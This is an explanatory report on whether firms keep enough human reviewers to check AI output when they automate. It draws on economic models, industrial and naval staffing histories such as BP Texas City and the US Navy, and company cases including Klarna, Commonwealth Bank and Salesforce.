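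Suppose a clerk's time on a complex disability claim costs $40. An AI system could decide the claim for $100, so the insurer uses the clerk. Checking the AI's decision properly would cost another $60, because a wrong refusal may go unnoticed for a year, and the insurer is willing to spend at most $20 on checking. With ten times the computing power, the AI's cost falls to $10. A clerk now costs $40, AI with a proper check costs $70, and AI without one costs $10. The insurer will choose the unchecked AI unless it expects the additional errors to cost it more than $30 a claim.

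That may be a bad choice for everyone else. If the AI wrongly refuses 2% of these claims and each refusal costs the claimant $5,000, the average harm is $100 a claim. If clerks are wrong half as often, the average harm is $50. Including the insurer's own costs, the total is $110 a claim with unchecked AI and $90 with clerks. The insurer still saves $30 a claim by using the AI, because the claimants bear the losses. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of unverified deployment "privately rational" and recommend liability rules that make firms pay for such harm.

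The argument applies to both goals, with a small difference in how firms judge the AI's cost. A firm cutting staff compares that cost with the wage it saves. An expanding firm often has no clerk to replace on the additional cases, so it compares the cost with what those cases would earn. Cutting staff can also make later checking more expensive if the firm loses experienced people or stops training juniors.

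Catalini and colleagues do not test their model on data, and part of their conclusion follows from how they set it up. In the model, computing power can't directly lower the cost of verification because they left it out of the equation for that cost. They also count any check that a machine can measure, such as an automated software test, as execution instead of verification. Under that definition, verification always consists of the checks that machines can't yet do. Even rapid progress in automated checking would not contradict the claim that human verification is the bottleneck, which makes the claim hard to test.

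The "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably, can also mislead. If both shares are 60% but only 40% of tasks are in both groups, the gap is zero, even though 20% of all tasks are ones that AI can do affordably but people can't verify affordably. That 20% is a better measure of the risk than the gap.

### Choosing staff and AI capacity together

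Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, starts from the opposite assumption, that people must review everything the AI produces. A software company has a fixed budget to divide between engineers and tokens, the small units of text by which AI providers charge. Its output is

output = A × N^(α+β) × T^β × e^(−λT),

where N is the number of engineers, T is the number of tokens each uses in a month, and A is the general efficiency of the workplace. The constants α and β determine how much engineers and tokens contribute, and λ is how quickly reviewing AI output overloads people. More tokens help at first, but eventually engineers spend so much time on review that the company produces less.

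With Montes de Oca's illustrative values (β = 0.4 and λ = 0.008 per million tokens), output peaks at 50 million tokens per engineer a month. Doubling usage to 100 million would reduce output by about 12%. On the same budget, a team of 24 can afford enough tokens per person to go past the peak, while a team of 50 can afford too few. A team of intermediate size does best.

In Montes de Oca's model, a firm that cares only about output still has a reason to keep reviewers, because overload reduces its output. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, the firm can skip the review and leave others to bear the damage. The model that better describes a real firm depends largely on who bears the harm from an error and how soon. A bug that stops a company's own product is closer to Montes de Oca's model, while a wrongly refused disability claim is closer to that of Catalini and colleagues.

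The two teams are not a forecast of what lean and large teams will do, because Montes de Oca, who works at a company called EnFi, lacked the data to estimate the constants and used a deliberately high token price of $300 per million. He notes that companies typically spend $150–250 a month per developer on AI coding, or 1–2% of the cost of employing one. At that level, he writes, the trade-off between engineers and tokens matters little, and the best token use per engineer is close to the point where output peaks. The effect of less predictable token use on team size is also uncertain. The best team gets smaller if the swings are unrelated to planned use, but stays nearly the same size if they grow with it.

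The model also leaves out shared review queues and specialist reviewers. With the illustrative constants, where α and β add up to 1, doubling both the engineers and the total tokens doubles output. A large team gains nothing from its size, so the model omits the advantage that Erlang C predicts for a pool of 100 reviewers. The model also doesn't count errors, so a team can reach the highest output without being well overseen.

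### Can AI make review cheaper?

If AI does part of the checking, 9.6 minutes a case may be enough. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of outputs that a firm can check. It adds the share that machines can check to the remainder multiplied by the fraction of that remainder that staff can cover. If machines can check 20% and staff can cover half the remainder, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If machines could check 60% and staff still covered half the remainder, the total would be 80%. The formula gives the same answer for both goals as long as staff time per case is the same. It does not measure how many errors are in the unchecked outputs.

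Faster review still takes more total time as volume grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that automatic checking reduces human effort per task, but that total effort on novel work still rises in line with the amount of work, because someone has to specify what a correct result is. If AI halved the review time for each case, a firm that handled five times as many cases would need 2.5 times as many review hours.

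How much an AI checker helps also depends on whether it misses the same errors as the system it checks. In the expanding firm, a checker that independently caught 90% of the 100 daily errors would leave ten for the reviewers, who would miss three, compared with the six that escape the staff-cutting firm without a checker. But if 40 of the errors came from a blind spot that both systems share, the checker would catch 54 of the other 60, leaving 46, and the reviewers would miss about 14. Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots like this create false confidence, though they also expect better monitoring tools to make human verification cheaper.

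Firms can also get more from the same review hours by choosing which cases people see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more problems than blanket oversight at the same low rate of false alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds, in a simulation of reviewer fatigue, that escalating every action can be less safe than escalating only some. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in theory that reviewers may also check less because it is in their interest, even without fatigue or bias.

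A firm can limit each reviewer's workload whichever method it uses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends defining a maximum sustainable load and, when the system exceeds it, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. An expanding firm can often pause some of its new business. A staff-cutting firm still handling its original 1,000 cases may have little it can postpone, and it has already let go the people it would want to add as reviewers.

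## What did earlier automation and lean staffing do to human control?

Refineries, warships, banks and car factories faced versions of this choice decades before AI. The best-known staff cuts are the ones that ended in disaster, because investigators could then demand internal emails and work rosters. Most cases in which staff numbers held up come from economists, who counted jobs but seldom asked who was checking the machines.

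### Two ideas from the 1980s

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, yet leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

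Automation makes people worse at both monitoring a process and taking it over. Operators who no longer run a process by hand lose the skill to do so, and they lose track of its current state. They then have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Monitoring is also hard because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

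She also noticed that a firm could automate, stop training its operators and see no harm for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and brought their old skills with them. Later recruits would not have those skills. It would take present-day evidence to show whether people who work with AI are losing skills in this way, and a few good years at the start would not rule it out.

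Bainbridge's argument that operators lose their skill when they only watch applies to a crew of any size. Staffing matters because operators have to leave their posts to practice, and a plant can send some of them to a simulator only if it has more operators than it needs to run.

Shoshana Zuboff, an American social scientist who studied paper mills and offices as computers arrived, thought managers had a choice about what workers would know. She pointed out in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) that a computer that controls a process also records it. Managers can use the computer to "automate", which replaces workers' knowledge, or to "informate", her word for giving workers the new data and teaching them to act on it. Mill operators had judged pulp by its look and feel. In a control room they had only numbers, and they needed time and teaching to connect the numbers with the pulp.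 Those who got both could understand the process better than before. Many managers held back from informating, partly because workers who could interpret the data needed managers less.

Zuboff's distinction applies to firms with either goal. The insurer from the earlier sections could double its claims and keep its clerks ignorant of how the AI system decides. It could also cut to twenty clerks and give each of them the system's full record of refusals, with time to study it. But a firm that cuts staff to save money has a reason not to teach those who remain, because teaching costs money too. BP's refinery at Texas City is an example.

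### Lean staffing at BP's Texas City refinery

In 1994 the oil company Amoco compared its refinery staffing with an industry benchmark. Matching the average of the benchmark's top quarter would require cutting headcount by 18% at Texas City and at Whiting, Indiana, and would save $22–33 million. Matching the best class would require a 31% cut and would save $42–61 million. These figures appear in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the federal investigation of the explosion that killed 15 people at Texas City in 2005. In a study for Amoco, the consulting firm McKinsey described the smaller crews as enough for normal operations, with "no additional personnel on hand to guard against 'peaks'" such as absences or emergency shutdowns.

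Lean staffing means employing only the people needed for normal operation, with no reserve for peaks, absences or emergencies. A reserve looks like waste on an ordinary day, so comparing only ordinary days will always favour removing it.

BP acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999, and that year it cut fixed costs by nearly 25%. Local managers planned to make part of that cut by employing about 15% fewer people. They also merged two control-room posts for board operators, who ran process units from computer screens. The merged post covered the isomerisation unit, which raises the octane of petrol, and a neighbouring unit. In 2001 managers added a third unit to the post.

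BP's own assessment found that the three units took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when all were running steadily, which left an hour and a half for anything unusual. Utilisation was therefore 87.5%, well above the 70% at which performance fell in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a study in which operators' workload more than doubled when a plant was in an abnormal state. If each unit normally took 3.5 hours and one took twice that, the shift would contain 14 hours of work.

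Starting up a unit is such a state, and people at the refinery knew it. In a 1996 staffing review, employees worried that minimum crews could not handle upsets like those the plant had already had. A safety review of the 1999 merger recommended an additional board operator for startups and shutdowns. Another safety review in 2001 required two board operators for any planned startup, but managers did not apply this to the part of the isomerisation unit that later exploded. An experienced supervisor raised the matter again by email five months before the accident.

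The crew restarted that part of the unit on 23 March 2005 with one board operator. The supervisor who knew the unit left during the morning for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of it replaced him. Two technicians who could have helped at the board were working elsewhere in the refinery. Oversight of the staffing decision was nominal. The startup procedure included a step for confirming that staffing was adequate but didn't define "adequate". A trainee ticked off the step, and the Board found no sign that anyone had discussed the question.

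Flammable liquid flowed into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out stayed closed. The level gauge could measure only about the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. it showed about eight feet and falling, when the liquid was actually at 158 feet. A backup alarm failed to sound. About sixteen minutes later, after the liquid had overflowed through a drum that vented to the open air, the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

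How much of this was due to staffing? The Board found many causes, and they relate to staffing in different ways.

| What the Board found | Relation to staffing |
|---|---|
| One board operator for three units during a startup | Direct |
| Operators on 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row | Partly direct, since a separate panel saw the refinery's high overtime as a symptom of understaffing |
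| Training department cut from 28 people to 8, and no simulators | Cuts to other staff, from the same pressure on costs |
| A wrong gauge, a dead alarm and a sight glass too dirty to see through | Maintenance |
| Flows into and out of the unit on separate screens | Design |
| A drum that vented to the open air, with occupied trailers as close as 121 feet | Design and siting |

A second board operator would have seen the same false level, and might not have calculated how much liquid was in the unit from the flows in and out, because BP had not taught its operators to do this. But a second operator could have kept the other screen open, and might have asked why nothing had left the tower since morning. This would probably have helped, though it might not have prevented the explosion.

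Better equipment would have been a more certain remedy. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) says that a flare system, which burns off escaping vapour, would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity. Modern controls can also stop the flow into a tower automatically. All 15 deaths occurred in or near the trailers, so where BP put the trailers mattered as much as anything the operator did.

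Automation did not make the staff cuts possible either. In 2004 the refinery's managers wrote that they were choosing to rely on people and operating procedures rather than new hardware wherever possible. They had cut the number of operators while making the plant depend on them more. A firm does the same if it names human review as its main safeguard against AI errors and then cuts reviewers.

The danger of the merged post was hard to see in the accident record, because crews had started the unit 18 times between April 2000 and the day of the explosion without a disaster. But the level and pressure in the tower both stayed within their limits in only one of the 19 startups, counting the one that ended in the explosion, and in 15 the liquid rose above the range of the gauge. The refinery's computers stored this data, but managers didn't investigate any of the deviations. Zuboff would have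 recognised this as a waste, because the data showed that operators were losing control of the tower and nobody used it to teach them.

### Crew cuts in the US Navy

The US Navy, though not a firm, had a goal of cutting staff, and there are unusually good figures on what happened. In October 2001 it began its "optimal manning" programme on one cruiser and one destroyer to test whether smaller crews could do the same work. It applied the results to other ships in 2004. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later compared the number of enlisted sailors the Navy said each ship needed with the number assigned to it. The first two rows of the table are averages per ship from GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), and the last row is calculated from them.

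| | Cruisers, 2001 | Cruisers, 2009 | Destroyers, 2001 | Destroyers, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailors required | 383 | 301 | 324 | 259 |
| Sailors assigned | 342 | 291 | 290 | 240 |
| Share of requirement met | 89% | 97% | 90% | 93% |

The average cruiser lost 51 sailors, yet by the Navy's own measure it became better staffed, because the required crew size fell faster than the actual one. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the Navy had lowered its estimate of demand, which can close the gap between demand and capacity on paper even while capacity shrinks.

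Part of the lower estimate came from changes to the Navy's staffing model. In 2002 the Navy raised the model's standard working week from 67 hours to 70 and reduced two allowances for time not spent directly on tasks. Officials told GAO that they made these changes to bring requirements down to the number of positions the Navy was already paying for. They thought the old requirements were too high, since the ships had long managed with fewer people. GAO found no evidence that the Navy had done the workload analysis its own rules required. If required positions fall in proportion to the hours each person works, the longer week alone accounts for about 16 of the 82 required positions that a cruiser lost. The smaller allowances removed additional positions, but the number depends on which tasks they applied to.

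#### Was it automation or the budget?

From the start, the Navy wanted smaller crews to save money. A Navy advisory panel explained in the Office of Naval Research's *Optimizing Surface Ship Manning* that the Navy's total budget had fallen by 40% since 1985, while the cost of operating and supporting the fleet had barely changed. Unless that cost fell, the Navy would have too little money for new ships. Another panel report from the Office of Naval Research described two ways to shrink the crews of existing ships. The Navy could install automation, which needed funding up front, or revise its staffing policies, which needed only commitment.

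The second way was cheaper, and it accounts for most of the specific changes GAO describes. Ships stopped posting lookouts on the left and right sides under typical conditions at sea. They also combined several watch stations, so that one sailor did what several had done. The pilot projects were also meant to make better use of technology, and some of the merged stations may have depended on it. But Armed Forces Journal's *Head count* (2011), a commentary by a retired Navy captain and a defence analyst, says that many of the technologies meant to replace sailors "were not funded or realized".

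No published figure separates the cuts due to automation from those due to budget, and the timing gives only a rough indication. The requirement for cruisers fell by 29 positions in fiscal year 2003, after the Navy changed its model and before it extended optimal manning beyond the pilot ships, and by another 46 the next year. The requirement for destroyers fell by only five in fiscal year 2003. The model change may therefore explain about a third of the cut on cruisers and much less on destroyers. The rest reflects a mix of new technology and new rules about who stands watch. The evidence suggests that the budget drove the cuts, and that the automation used to justify them often arrived late or not at all.

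Armed Forces Journal reports that designers of the Zumwalt-class destroyer started from a crew of zero, analysed more than 18,000 tasks and arrived at 148 people before construction began. This doesn't show that 148 was enough, and both writers worked in fields that promote this approach to design. But it does show what cuts that follow from automation would look like, with designers analysing the work first and then setting the number of people.

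#### What the smaller crews could and couldn't do

Sailors on the 11 ships that GAO visited said the cuts had harmed the ships. Destroyers that could once take on supplies at two stations at once could now use only one, so they spent longer steaming close beside another ship, which is dangerous. Crews now needed outside help to prepare for major inspections.

The Navy and BP cut formal training while also cutting the staff who could teach on the job. In 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month course for junior officers with computer discs to complete aboard ship, saving about $50 million a year. Leaders on the ships told GAO that sailors and officers who had trained by computer needed more teaching on the job, and that smaller crews had fewer people to provide it. BP had also replaced classroom teaching with computer-based courses to save money while it cut operators. In both places, the managers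 of the training budget could reasonably expect experienced colleagues to fill the gap, but those colleagues were being removed by the managers of the staffing budget.

The harm did not show up clearly in GAO's data on accidents and inspections. Cruisers and destroyers had between one and seven serious accidents a year from 2001 to 2009, with no definite trend. Inspectors declared one ship unfit for sustained combat between 2003 and 2007, then three in 2008 and three in 2009, but they examined fewer than twenty ships a year. Outside help with the inspections may also have hidden a decline. Though inconclusive, this is the least selective evidence in the Navy case, because GAO looked at all the ships and not only those that crashed.

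*Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, reports that by 2015 the Navy was spending about $0.6 million less per destroyer each year on personnel than when optimal manning began, but $9.3 million more on maintenance. Long deployments and postponed repairs also raised maintenance costs, so the whole increase can't be attributed to smaller crews. Still, GAO concluded that the decline in the ships' condition after the cuts had cost more than the cuts saved, and the Navy reversed some of the cuts.

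Admiral John Harvey, who then commanded the Navy's Fleet Forces, told Congress in 2010 that each efficiency plan rested on assumptions, and that when the assumptions failed, "the plan didn't change" (House Armed Services Committee, *Fleet Readiness*, 2010). His explanation applies well beyond ships. Optimal manning assumed strong maintenance support on shore, but the support did not come and the crews stayed small. CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy, lists the downsizing of training groups and the consolidation of shore maintenance centres among the changes of that period. Harvey had seen the same thing in the late 1970s on a frigate with a minimal crew, when staff at the shore facility laughed at him for bringing them a list of repairs.

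#### Shortfalls and the 2017 collisions

The Navy began to raise its crew requirements again but did not fill them. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) reports that the average shortfall in enlisted crew grew from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020. Part of the increase came from a more realistic requirement, so crews did not shrink by that much. The report's monthly data show that required positions rose by about 28 per ship between October 2016 and July 2020, while funded positions rose by about 13. Until 2021 the Navy reported crew levels relative to funded positions, which made the shortfall look smaller.

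The Navy's staffing figures also hid a shortage of skill. One measure tracks how many sailors a ship has, and another tracks whether they have the right experience. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) found that the experience measure counted some junior sailors as filling senior posts.

In June 2017 the destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship off Japan, and in August the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. The two collisions killed seventeen sailors, and GAO states that crewing shortfalls contributed to them. According to Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls* (2021), investigations found that the Fitzgerald had gone for some time without quartermasters, the sailors who specialise in navigation, and that the McCain had borrowed sailors from other ships who had no training on its steering system.

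The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the probable cause of the McCain collision was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. None of the 27 findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*, mentions the size of the crew.

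One sailor on the bridge was controlling both steering and speed as the ship entered busy waters, and the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the speed controls. During the handover, someone transferred the steering to the second station by mistake. The first sailor thought the steering had failed, but it was still working. The crew had put the system in a backup mode that lacked the usual safeguard against such transfers, and the NTSB found that the touch-screen design had made errors more likely. The crew could probably have avoided the collision by pressing one emergency button.

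The trouble began when the captain put a second sailor on the controls. This did not help, because neither sailor understood the system or what it had done, and they had to take over from it within minutes in a busy shipping lane. Their situation is much closer to Bainbridge's irony than to a simple lack of crew.

The NTSB did find that the bridge crew were acutely fatigued, and fatigue is the most likely link to staffing. Pendleton reports that a 2014 Navy study found sailors were on duty 108 hours a week instead of the planned 81, and slept less as a result. But long hours and poor training also had causes other than smaller crews. Both ships were based in Japan, where cruisers and destroyers had no dedicated training periods, while those based in the United States spent about a quarter of their time on training. By June 2017, 37% of the Japan-based crews' warfare certifications had expired,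 up from 7% in early 2015. The crew cuts of the early 2000s cannot explain that jump, because most were more than ten years old by then and the Navy had already reversed some.

### Automation without staff cuts

The cash machine is the standard example of automation that did not destroy jobs. James Bessen, an American economist, describes it in "Toil and Technology" (2015). Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, and the number of tellers in an average urban branch in the United States fell from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, helped by looser rules on where they could do so. The total number of tellers therefore held steady or rose slightly until about 2010. It has since fallen steeply as customers have moved to online banking.

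Bessen measured employment and did not ask who oversaw the machines. That omission hardly matters here, because cash machines needed little oversight. A cash machine does a narrow task, and the customer checks the result by counting the notes. The tellers who kept their jobs moved towards selling and advice, which gave them no particular power to check or override a machine. This case offers insurers little reassurance, because claimants often can't tell whether a refusal is wrong.

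Toyota comes closer to measuring control. Its practice of stopping production when there is a problem dates from a 1920s automatic loom that stopped itself when a thread broke. On its assembly lines, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord or press a button. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches a set point. Workers therefore have the authority to override production, and managers can count how often they use it because each pull sets off a signal.

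Lean production is different from lean staffing in the sense that McKinsey described to Amoco. Researchers coined the term "lean production" in the 1980s for Toyota's methods, which reduce stocks, waiting and defects. Toyota keeps a team leader for every handful of workers, and these leaders do not normally have a full-time place on the line, so they provide a reserve that Texas City lacked. Lean staffing would leave nobody free to respond when a worker pulled the cord to call for help.

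Paul Adler studied a Californian factory that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. His "Time-and-Motion Regained" (1993) reports that when demand fell in the late 1980s, the factory kept its workers and used the slack for training and improvements. This is the rare option from the first section, in which a firm spends saved hours on something other than output. Adler also credited job security with making workers willing to suggest efficiencies, since they did not fear that a good idea would put someone out of work.

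Toyota isn't a pure example of automation with steady staff, though, because its self-stopping loom was valuable partly for letting one worker mind dozens of looms. Workers also usually pull the cord for problems they can see, such as a loose part or a missed bolt. The number of cord pulls has the same weakness as an insurer's override rate, since it doesn't show how many defects went unnoticed.

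The best recent evidence on employment comes from Japanese nursing homes, where robots include lifting aids and sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. In "Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes" (2024), Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston followed homes over time and found that those adopting robots had more staff afterwards and less trouble keeping them. The increase was mainly among care workers on part-time or temporary contracts. Homes with robots also used physical restraints less, and their residents had fewer pressure sores.

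Restraints and sores are measures of care, which most studies of automation and jobs lack, but they don't show whether staff checked the robots. A bed sensor that misses a fall, or raises so many false alarms that carers stop responding, would affect these figures only indirectly. The sensors also watch people, so carers use them to supervise residents more than they supervise the sensors themselves. Other employers can learn only a limited amount from these homes, because they were already short of workers and minimum-staffing rules restricted how far they could have cut.

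In all three cases, staff numbers held up for a time, and only the Toyota case includes anything like an override. The cases give little direct support to the claim that output growth preserves human control, but they do show that automation does not by itself force an employer to cut staff. A rule about who may stop the line and a reserve of people to respond protected control at Toyota, and a growing firm could easily lack both.

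### What carries over to AI

Accident reports alone can't measure the effect of lean staffing, because they cover only failures. Investigators studied Texas City because it exploded, and there are no comparable reports on refineries that merged two control-room posts and ran safely for thirty years. Most large organisations are short of staff somewhere, so an investigator who looks for a shortage after a disaster will usually find one. Measuring the effect would require accident rates at lean and well-staffed plants with similar equipment. GAO's count of accidents at sea comes closer to this, and it showed no clear effect.

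These reports are better evidence of how a reserve disappears than of how often its absence causes harm. Several parts of that process aren't specific to tanks or ships. The savings appear in this year's budget, while the costs come later and often in someone else's budget. The people who set the staffing standard can relax it until the current crew looks sufficient. Like the Navy, an insurer could decide that a task takes less time, allowing a clerk five minutes to review a claim instead of ten, and its figures would then show no shortage of reviewers. It could also cut clerks because it expects a better AI system, as the Navy cut sailors because it expected new technology, and keep the cuts even when the system performs worse than promised.

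Other parts of these accidents are poor guides to AI review. The Texas City operator and the sailors on the McCain had to notice one rare event in real time. Most people who review AI's work see small errors regularly, so they get plenty of practice at spotting the common ones, though perhaps little at doing the work themselves. They can often take their time, and a firm can review and correct past decisions, whereas nobody can reverse an explosion. Software is also easier to pause than a half-filled tower. Reviewers in different cities can share one queue when work piles up, while a ship at sea has only the crew aboard.

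In some respects AI is harder to control than a refinery. A working gauge would have shown the tower's true level, but someone has to read the file to judge whether an insurer has refused a disability claim fairly. Investigators also examine an explosion, while wrong refusals can go unnoticed for months, and nobody may ever check how many reviewers were on duty.

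## What happened to oversight in firms that used AI to cut staff?

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Salesforce and Ford are among the best-known companies in the debate about replacing staff with AI. Of the four, only Ford has described giving people more power to check its AI, and there is little evidence that it lost those people because of AI. The other three talked mainly about headcount, cost and customer satisfaction, which don't show how often people check the AI's work or overturn it.

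The table puts the same five questions to each company.

| | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank | Salesforce | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goal did it state? | Do more with fewer employees | Faster help for callers | Fewer support staff | Better quality |
| How did staff change? | 5,527 employees in 2022, 2,795 in 2025 | 45 job cuts announced, then withdrawn | Support staff cut from 9,000 to about 5,000 | About 350 experienced specialists hired or promoted |
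| How did volume change? | Active customers up 28% in 2025 | Disputed | About 3 million conversations, with no earlier figure | Millions of AI inspections, with no earlier figure |
| Who can check the AI? | Outsourced agents and complaints teams, if a customer asks | Not stated | Support staff, for cases the AI escalates | Veteran engineers, who can also reprogram it |
| Who says so? | Company filings and the chief executive | The bank and a union | The chief executive, on a podcast | Ford's managers and spokespeople |

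### Klarna's cuts and its small reversal

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, wanted to get more done and employ fewer people. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in August 2024 that "we can do much more with less" and that the company talked internally of shrinking to about 2,000 employees, Fortune (2024) reported. Klarna had 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 two years later. In the filing for its share sale, Klarna attributed the fall to a decision to reduce headcount and use AI more, according to the trade news site Banking Dive. It had 2,795 employees at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

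Klarna's business grew at the same time. Klarna (2026) reported that revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 104% higher than three years earlier, and that it had 118 million active customers. In 2025 alone, the number of customers per employee rose from about 27,000 to 42,000. Klarna therefore did what it said it would, and is one of the firms that both cut staff and expanded output.

But most of those employees don't answer customers. Klarna outsources customer service, so the agents whose work its AI assistant took over don't appear in the headcount. Siemiatkowski mentioned "the few thousand human agents" in a Bloomberg interview that appeared in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). In its annual report, Klarna explains how it supervises these agents but not how many there are. The best-documented staff cut in this debate therefore affected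 a different group from the one that matters most for overseeing the assistant.

Klarna launched its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, in February 2024. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats, according to Sacra's investor research, *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. On those figures, people still handled more than a million chats that month. Klarna first said the assistant did the work of 700 agents. By November 2025 it was claiming the work of 853 agents and savings of $60 million, according to Global Payroll Association's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). The agent counts are estimates of the assistant's work and don't show that 853 people left.

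The timing of the savings also makes it hard to credit the assistant with all of them. Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, points out that Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed. They fell less in 2024, to $203 million. Klarna's headcount also shrank more in 2023 than in 2024.

In May 2025 many news outlets reported that Klarna had changed its mind. Siemiatkowski had told Bloomberg that concentrating on cost had led to "lower quality", according to *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* by March (2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a human. Fortune (2025) reports that Klarna had only two new agents at the time, both freelancers who worked remotely and chose their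 own schedules, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41). Klarna hoped that such freelancers would eventually replace its outsourced agents.

Klarna's plan was to replace one group of people with another, and it didn't take any work back from the AI. Later that month Siemiatkowski clarified that Klarna was not retreating from AI in customer service, and the company's workforce shrank by another 18% over the year. Press accounts of the pilot focus on schedules and pay, so it is unclear what the freelancers were allowed to decide, or whether anyone asked them to check the assistant.

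Most of the oversight that Klarna describes starts when a customer raises a problem. If the assistant can't solve it, the customer can ask for a person or request a call back. Specialist teams handle complicated complaints, and agents can change an outcome by writing off a vulnerable customer's debt. Staff also classify every complaint by cause and compile monthly reports on trends, which could reveal a recurring fault in the assistant if enough customers complained about it.

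Customers often can't check the answers that Klarna's AI assistant gives them. Fortune reports that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, told his followers that it recited documents exactly and quickly passed him to a person. He was unimpressed, but an assistant that hands over quickly is fairly safe. Oversight is harder when a customer gets a confident but wrong answer about a late fee, believes it and pays. Klarna reviews its outsourced agents' performance with their managers every week and visits their workplaces at least once a year. Its chapter on customers describes no similar routine for reading samples of the assistant's conversations, though it may have one.

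Customers' access to human staff may also become less equal. Sacra expects Klarna to reserve human agents for complicated cases, valuable moments and premium members. If that happened, a customer's chance of getting a person to override the assistant would depend partly on how much she paid.

Changes among Klarna's own employees could affect how well they understand its systems. In 2025 the number aged 30 or under fell by 39%, while the number of older employees fell by 12%. Some of the younger group turned 31, but the gap suggests that Klarna had fewer beginners learning the business. It also lost 29% of its managers, about twice the rate for everyone else.

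### Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn cuts

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it no longer needed 45 customer service staff because an AI "voice bot" was now answering simple calls. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that these were half of the 90 jobs the bank planned to cut. A spokesman said the bank's investment in AI was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help", according to *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (Cyber Daily, 2025). The bank did not present the change as a way to save money, so anyone who classified it by the spokesman's statement would have missed the staff cut.

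The bank and its staff disagreed about call volume. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Staff told their union that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. Both claims could be true if the bot took 2,000 calls a week while other calls rose by more than that.

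Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks small for 45 jobs. It works out at about 44 calls a week for each job, or nine a working day. If an agent normally answers 30 calls a day, about 13 people could handle all 2,000. The calls may have been unusually long, or the bank may have had other reasons for cutting the jobs.

The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. The bank told Information Age, a technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that calls would keep rising for months. The bank did not say in its statement that the bot had performed badly.

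The 45 people, less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff, could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take the redundancy payment. Those who stayed did the same work as before, so the reversal preserved capacity but did not restore any authority people had already lost.

Team leaders in a call centre usually take the difficult calls and listen to recordings of other people's calls. When they have to answer ordinary calls, they no longer have time to check recordings, even though nobody has left yet. BP's Texas City refinery had the same problem on a busy day, when it had no one in reserve.

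The staff answering the phones could see from their own work that calls were not falling as the bank claimed, and they could contest the claim through their union and a tribunal. Staff at a firm without either might have noticed just as quickly but been unable to change the outcome. Neither the bank nor the union said who, if anyone, listened to the calls that the bot handled alone.

### Salesforce's smaller support team

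A list of famous cases can make it seem that most AI staff cuts fail, because reversals attract attention. Salesforce, an American customer-management software company, cut far more deeply than Commonwealth Bank and did not reverse course. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had reduced the support team "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*).

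Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* reports that the cut took about eight months and that the company had more than 76,400 employees in January 2025. Support staff fell from about 12% of the company to less than 7%. Benioff called this a rebalancing, and some of the 4,000 workers may have moved to other jobs at Salesforce. If so, the company would have kept their knowledge even though they no longer worked in support.

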